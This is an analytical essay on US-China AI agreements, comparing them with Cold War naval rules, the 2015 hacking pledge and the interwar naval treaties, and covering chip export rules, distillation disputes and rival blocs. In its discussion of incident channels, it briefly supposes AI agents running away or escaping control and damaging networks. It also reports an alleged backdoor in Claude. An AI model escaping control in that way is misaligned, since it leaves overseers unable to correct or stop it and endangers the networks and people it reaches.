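The pattern of the decline also suggests that the agreement was not the main cause. The promise applied only to commercial theft, but Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that FireEye saw fewer intrusions against both private companies and public bodies. If the promise had been the main cause, spying on public bodies should have continued much as before. FireEye concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" over several years, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low*.

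Another Lawfare article is more favourable. According to it, the theft of American intellectual property declined steadily before the agreement, then fell rapidly to almost nothing afterwards. It also argues that critics overlooked how useful private security firms would be, because their figures gave both governments evidence of good faith. That point is fair and important for AI. American officials could discuss FireEye's numbers in public without revealing what their own spies knew.

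But the firms could count only the intrusions they found, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that Chinese hackers might have become stealthier. After the agreement, FireEye still saw suspected Chinese groups inside the networks of semiconductor makers, a healthcare organisation and a company that made navigation software. Some of this might have been permitted military spying, since navigation software guides both missiles and delivery vans. An agreement that permits spying for military purposes but not commercial ones is very hard to enforce when the same stolen file can serve both.

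The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014, so part of it apparently continued through the years when FireEye's figures looked best.

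By then the two governments were also in a trade war. It's hard to say whether the increase in hacking or the trade dispute came first, since officials said the hacking had worsened over the previous year, and Washington had opened the trade investigation behind its tariffs in August 2017. Beijing may have decided that it no longer gained anything from restraint, or the civilian ministry may have taken over work that the army had done more clumsily. Either way, the agreement lasted about as long as the relationship that produced it, and at most it sped up a decline in hacking that was already under way.

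### Naval limits between the wars

The 1922 Washington treaty set total battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and largely stopped the building of new battleships for ten years. The powers scrapped ships they had already paid for. In return for accepting a smaller share than the United States and Britain, Japan got their promise not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

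The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held for over a decade and saved a great deal of money. But the treaty capped the size and guns of each cruiser, not the number of cruisers, so the navies began competing to build large ones. Negotiators failed to close this gap at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. By then the treaty's lower ratio for Japan had become a political grievance there, and many Japanese naval officers saw it as a mark of inferiority. An ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few months after his government accepted the London terms.

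Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, while the naval limits were still in force. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the main limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Lippert gives the Washington treaty a score of 0.4 and the London treaties a score of 0, because the London treaties failed to reduce tension and the parties were at war within a decade.

The Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 also scores 0. It allowed Germany a fleet about a third the size of Britain's. Germany stayed within that limit until Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, partly because German shipyards could not have built more in that time. Germany would have kept to the limit without an agreement. The agreement may have reassured some people in London when they had most reason to worry.

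The Washington treaty also allows a rare comparison, because it bound several pairs of countries to the same terms over the same years. It gave the United States some years without a battleship race against either Britain or Japan. The United States and Britain, naval competitors in 1921, used those years to settle their differences and became allies, while the United States and Japan went to war. The limits can't explain such different results. Washington and London had little else to fight over, whereas Washington and Tokyo disagreed about who should dominate China and the western Pacific.

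### How these lessons apply to AI

The cases differ in what they covered, who ran them and how easily each side could see what the other was doing.

| | Incidents at sea, 1972 | Commercial hacking, 2015 | Washington treaty, 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Manoeuvres near the other side's ships and aircraft | Theft of trade secrets to help companies | Total battleship tonnage and some Pacific bases |
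| Who ran it | Naval officers, meeting every year | Political leaders and law-enforcement officials | Governments, with no standing body |
| How each side checked | Its own crews saw what happened | Security firms and intelligence agencies | Ships were hard to hide in a shipyard |
| What happened | Survived the worst years of the 1980s | Eroded within about three years | Lapsed after 1936 |

All three agreements were narrow, so a narrow scope is clearly not enough to make an agreement work. It helped at sea because captains who gave up dangerous manoeuvres had no other permitted way to frighten an opposing crew. It helped less with battleships because admirals could ask for cruisers instead. An incident channel for AI resembles the rules at sea, since warning a rival about a runaway agent doesn't move the danger elsewhere. A cap on training compute resembles the battleship limits, because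 developers would put their effort into better algorithms. Rules that covered only AI companies would also leave out military laboratories, much as the naval rules left out coastguards.

Contact between naval officers seems to have mattered a good deal in 1980. Officers on both sides wanted to bring their crews home, and they could discuss a near-collision without discussing Afghanistan. The closest equivalents in AI are the people who test models and respond to security breaches. Many of them work for companies, and the official dialogue takes place through the trade talks, so they would need a formal role before they could hold similar discussions.

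The 1972 agreement also required the annual review, which gave Cifrino his argument against postponing it. Washington and Beijing promised only a next meeting in 2026, and no public record confirms that it took place. Writing a fixed yearly date into the text would be a simple improvement, because the side that cancelled would be breaking a commitment. Either side could still cancel, as Beijing did in 2022 with the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the 1998 agreement also left out the special signals that American and Soviet ships used to tell each other what they were about to do.

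The hardest condition for AI agreements to meet is that each side can observe the other's conduct. A captain can see a ship crossing his bow, but nobody outside a company can see what it is training. Governments could observe whether a rival followed the rules proposed for uncrewed ships and aircraft, but not whether it kept a promise to keep a person in charge of a weapon. Compliance with the hacking agreement was partly observable, which suggests a partial remedy. Independent security firms could publish counts of intrusions by AI agents and trace them to a country or a developer, giving both governments figures to discuss. But experience with the hacking agreement also shows that a falling count may only mean that intruders have become harder to catch.

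Reciprocity may best explain why the naval rules outlasted the promise on hacking. Each navy protected its own sailors by following the rules, and each changed its behaviour when the other complained. On hacking, the United States gave up little, because it already said it did not steal secrets for American companies. China gave up something useful, largely to avoid sanctions. Once relations worsened and penalties came anyway, China had much less reason to keep the promise.

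An exchange of warnings about AI accidents could be reciprocal, like the 1972 rules on incidents at sea, because both countries have powerful agents that might escape control and networks that those agents might damage. Limits on frontier models would be more like the hacking promise or the naval ratios, with one side giving up more than the other. But *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the 1972 rules rested on a common American and Soviet interest in free movement at sea, which the United States and China do not share. For AI, the common interest would have to be a fear of accidents, and that fear would have to stay strong even when one government thought it was about to win the race.

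## Restrictions and rival blocs alongside the AI talks

A US rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, had a large part in writing the rule, according to an announcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Both governments have kept adding restrictions like this while discussing shared dangers.

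### Agreements and restrictions side by side

The table lists each agreement with restrictive acts from roughly two months before and after it. The Busan truce had no AI terms, but it is a useful comparison.

| Agreement | Shortly before | Shortly after | Less hostile afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | US limits investment in Chinese AI and chips (28 October) | US restricts sales of high-speed memory and blacklists 140 organisations (2 December); China bans gallium and germanium exports to the US (3 December); US plans worldwide chip licensing (January) | No |
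| Busan, 30 October 2025: trade truce | US extends export bans to blacklisted firms' subsidiaries (29 September); China tightens rare-earth controls, including for some AI uses (9 October) | Both suspend those measures for a year; China reportedly bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres (November); Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip (8 December) | Mostly yes |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026: AI dialogue | Anthropic refuses a Chinese think tank access to Mythos (April), a company's decision | US cuts foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models (12 June); US limits research with listed Chinese institutions (July) | No |
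| New York and Washington, 20–25 September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | US drafts a letter telling partners to choose a bloc (August); Chinese database reports a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba bans it (by early September); US accuses six Chinese firms of distillation (8 September) | US restricts remote access to chips (15 November); China threatens countermeasures (17 November) | No |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: action plan, and human control by Bessent's account | The same chip rule and Chinese warning; US and nine partners sign a technology-security declaration (15 November) | US Congress considers stricter chip controls (early December) | Too early to tell |

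Only the Busan agreement, which dealt with the restrictions themselves, was followed by a clear easing. Each government had a new measure the other wanted removed, and they traded concessions. The AI agreements left out export controls, so they gave neither side a reason to lift any. But the Busan trade also gives a government that expects to bargain later a reason to add restrictions now.

The table also shows that restrictions have not stopped the leaders from meeting. It can't show that the AI talks failed to help, because nobody knows how many restrictions there would have been without them. A restriction soon after a summit also means little by itself. If the two governments together announced one notable restriction a month on average, at times unrelated to summits, the chance of at least one in the two months after any given summit would still be 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. The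 chip rule appears in two rows because it came after the Washington summit and before the Shenzhen one.

Some entries also have causes largely unrelated to the talks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the chip rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling into China and predictions of tough questions from Congress. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to all foreigners, including those from America's allies. China's restrictions are probably undercounted, because its officials can tell companies privately what not to buy.

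### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

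The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 760 chips would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to serve some customers abroad, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Sites that share their workload count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its order over linked buildings.

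Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The harm to China could be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely.

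Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, AsiaOne reported. American officials may see the rule as closing a loophole in an old policy, but to Beijing it removes a legal way to get computing power, four days after it was announced and while the presidents were meeting.

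### Models and distillation

Washington has also begun to restrict models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare, though access to Mythos 5 remained narrower. The order came less than a month after China announced the AI dialogue, which probably made it harder for Beijing to tell safety measures from attempts to hold China back.

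China was also considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report. That would be a big change for a country whose developers have won foreign users by publishing their models' weights.

The angriest dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability without anyone stealing the weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the technique isn't illegal in itself. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

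On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

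If distillation explains most of China's progress, stopping it would protect the American lead and give Beijing less to offer in a bargain over limits. If it explains only a little, sanctions would cause a quarrel without changing the race much. Either way, distillation is hard to stop, because a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

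Each side's accusations prompt more from the other. According to Xiao, the debate in Washington intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The United States has also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds, and the Chinese warning about Claude rested on similar grounds. Either government could be right about a particular flaw, but both have a commercial interest in finding flaws in the other country's products.

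### Whether talks and restrictions can be kept apart

Xiao thinks these acts could set off a cycle of escalation that undermines the AI dialogue. If Chinese officials suspect that the safety agenda is another way to slow them down, they may send cautious delegates, and the Americans may then conclude that China isn't serious.

Bessent thinks competition and talks can proceed separately. In his New York speech, reported by The Straits Times, he said the two countries could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". After Shenzhen, he argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that keeping humans involved in military operations had nothing to do with competition. Chris McGuire similarly proposes tighter chip controls alongside separate safety agreements.

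Past summits support Bessent's view. The Biden administration introduced its first sweeping chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. Xi met Biden within about five weeks both times, and at the second meeting they agreed to hold the first AI dialogue. But restrictions that don't prevent talks can still take over part of the agenda, as the Geneva session showed.

Governments do link separate issues when they care enough. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2025 the United States did the same even to an ally, pausing a technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade complaints, including British food standards and a tax on digital services. It seems optimistic to expect the United States to keep technology separate from trade in its dealings with China when it could not do so with Britain.

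The behaviour of officials below the presidents would be better evidence. If Xiao is right, a new restriction should be followed by cancelled technical sessions, more junior delegates or slower answers, even while tariff talks continue. If Bessent is right, sessions should go ahead as scheduled, and duty officers should answer alerts as quickly when relations are bad as when they are good. There is no public record of the November session, which fits Xiao's account but could also reflect ordinary bureaucratic delay. The February licence deadline will be another test, because Chinese companies may lose computing power just when technical work should be under way.

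Each reading may be right about different agreements. An incident channel could survive a trade fight, but a limit on frontier models is much harder to separate from chip controls, because the controls help determine who would be ahead when the limit took effect.

### Agreements within each bloc

Both powers have found it easier to agree with their friends.

| Arrangement | Members | Main terms | Open to the rival? |
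|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS, second pillar | Australia, Britain, United States | Joint work on military AI, autonomy and other technologies; easier defence trade | No |
| Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Britain, United States | Non-binding cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy | No |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | About two dozen, including Japan, South Korea, India and the EU | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains, investment and protecting technology | No |
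| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | 38 founders, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Brazil | Intergovernmental body for AI cooperation, governance and training | Perhaps on paper, but the US stays outside |
| China-Russia cooperation | China, Russia | Consultations, joint research and diplomatic coordination | No |

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021. The pact is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second pillar covers AI. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries operated drones and ground vehicles as one group, exchanged AI models between the machines and retrained some of the models in flight. In 2024 they removed licensing requirements from much of their defence trade. These steps reduce delays among the allies, and they also mean that Chinese commanders must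 plan for three armed forces that can share targeting software.

The British-American deal promises joint research and closer work between the two countries' AI testing institutes. Outsiders worry less about close allies exchanging test methods than about them sharing a weapon. The deal's pause in December 2025 shows that a non-binding memorandum does little to protect cooperation, even between friendly countries.

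Pax Silica is a larger American project to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Digital Policy Alert dates its first summit to 12 December 2025. India signed in February 2026, which *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) describes as sooner than expected. A second summit followed on 25 June, where the European Commission signed for the whole EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Jewish Insider counted nine new parties that day (*State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026), while Digital Policy Alert counted ten.

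Pax Silica members promise to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control by countries or entities of concern", according to the text printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The clause doesn't name China, but Jewish Insider says the project is meant to reduce dependence on it.

On 15 November ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that they will set up joint working groups and try to stop unauthorised transfers of technical knowledge.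 Four days later, the American chip rule imposed new licence requirements on shipments to Singapore, even though it had signed, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt.

China's organisation has a broader stated purpose. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent body, headquartered in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for people from developing countries. It describes the organisation as a push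 to shape global rules outside the UN system, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's insistence that the United Nations should be at the centre.

Membership reached 38 within a month, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The organisation is still getting started. In November China became the first founder to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

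Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica summit. That makes it hard to see WAICO simply as China's answer to Pax Silica, as Xiao notes some people in Washington do. But the American project may have given Beijing a reason to recruit faster.

Cooperation between China and Russia is harder to assess because the two governments have published few details. Their officials discussed military AI in Beijing in early 2024, and the two presidents promised regular consultations on AI that May. At the end of the year, Vladimir Putin told his government and the state-controlled bank Sberbank to work with China on AI research. Russia later became a founding member of WAICO. The two countries may be working together closely on military AI or doing very little. They voted differently on the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

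### How friendship inside a bloc worries those outside

An agreement among partners can alarm a rival even if none of the partners has become more hostile. Suppose China buys a vital component from three countries, and each has a 50 per cent chance of cutting off supplies in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is 12.5 per cent. If they agree to act together, it quadruples to 50 per cent, even though the partners have only made their policies consistent, which saves them arguments over licences and lost sales.

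The partners have fears too. During the tariff war, China used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate against the United States, so other buyers have good reason to find new suppliers together. The security dilemma applies to supply chains as well. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicted that excluding China would raise their costs and slow innovation.

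Blocs do more damage when they demand exclusive loyalty. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had endorsed an American statement on AI opportunity. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives". It didn't name China, but Kazakhstan had alarmed officials in Washington by joining both the American and Chinese groups, the only country then known to have done so. Al Manassa, reporting while the letter was still unsent, warned that countries forced to choose could face American chip controls if they sided with China, or lose Chinese training, open models and infrastructure support if they sided with the United States.

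Officials can defend the demand on the grounds that a country in both groups might pass protected technology from one to the other. That risk is a reason to guard particular chips and files, but it doesn't explain why a Kazakh official should not attend a Chinese training course on AI. A country in both groups could also help in a dispute by hosting technical meetings or explaining each side's proposals to the other.

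If a body were open to both rivals, neither could use it to organise a boycott of the other, and each would learn the rules while they were still in draft. However, members would share less, and if the group needed consensus, either power could block its decisions. A sensible compromise would be for each bloc to keep its supply chains and military projects closed but open its work on incident reports and testing standards to everyone. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to admit the other to anything valuable, and smaller countries would not have to pick one set of safety definitions.

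### What analysts made of the summits

Most analysts expected little from the September summit. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Xi's openness to boundaries with Trump's social media post that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might lead to closer ties later. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had declared AI vital to global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

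Companies face the same pressure. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman, who was also slowing OpenAI's work, said that competition did not justify recklessness. Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". A president who believes this can accept a hotline but will be reluctant to accept a limit that might cause his country to lose.

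The Shenzhen meeting gave sceptics little reason to change their minds. Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said he was approaching the December summit in Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

Morrison Foerster's lawyers, writing about export controls and not the summit, saw a clear long-term trend of Washington tightening China's access to computing power since 2022, though "in fits and starts". The pauses have sometimes come with trade deals, as after Busan. On 3 December, according to The Washington Sun, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill and was waiting for Trump's approval. His decision may be better evidence of whether the Shenzhen summit changed American policy than anything either government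 published there.
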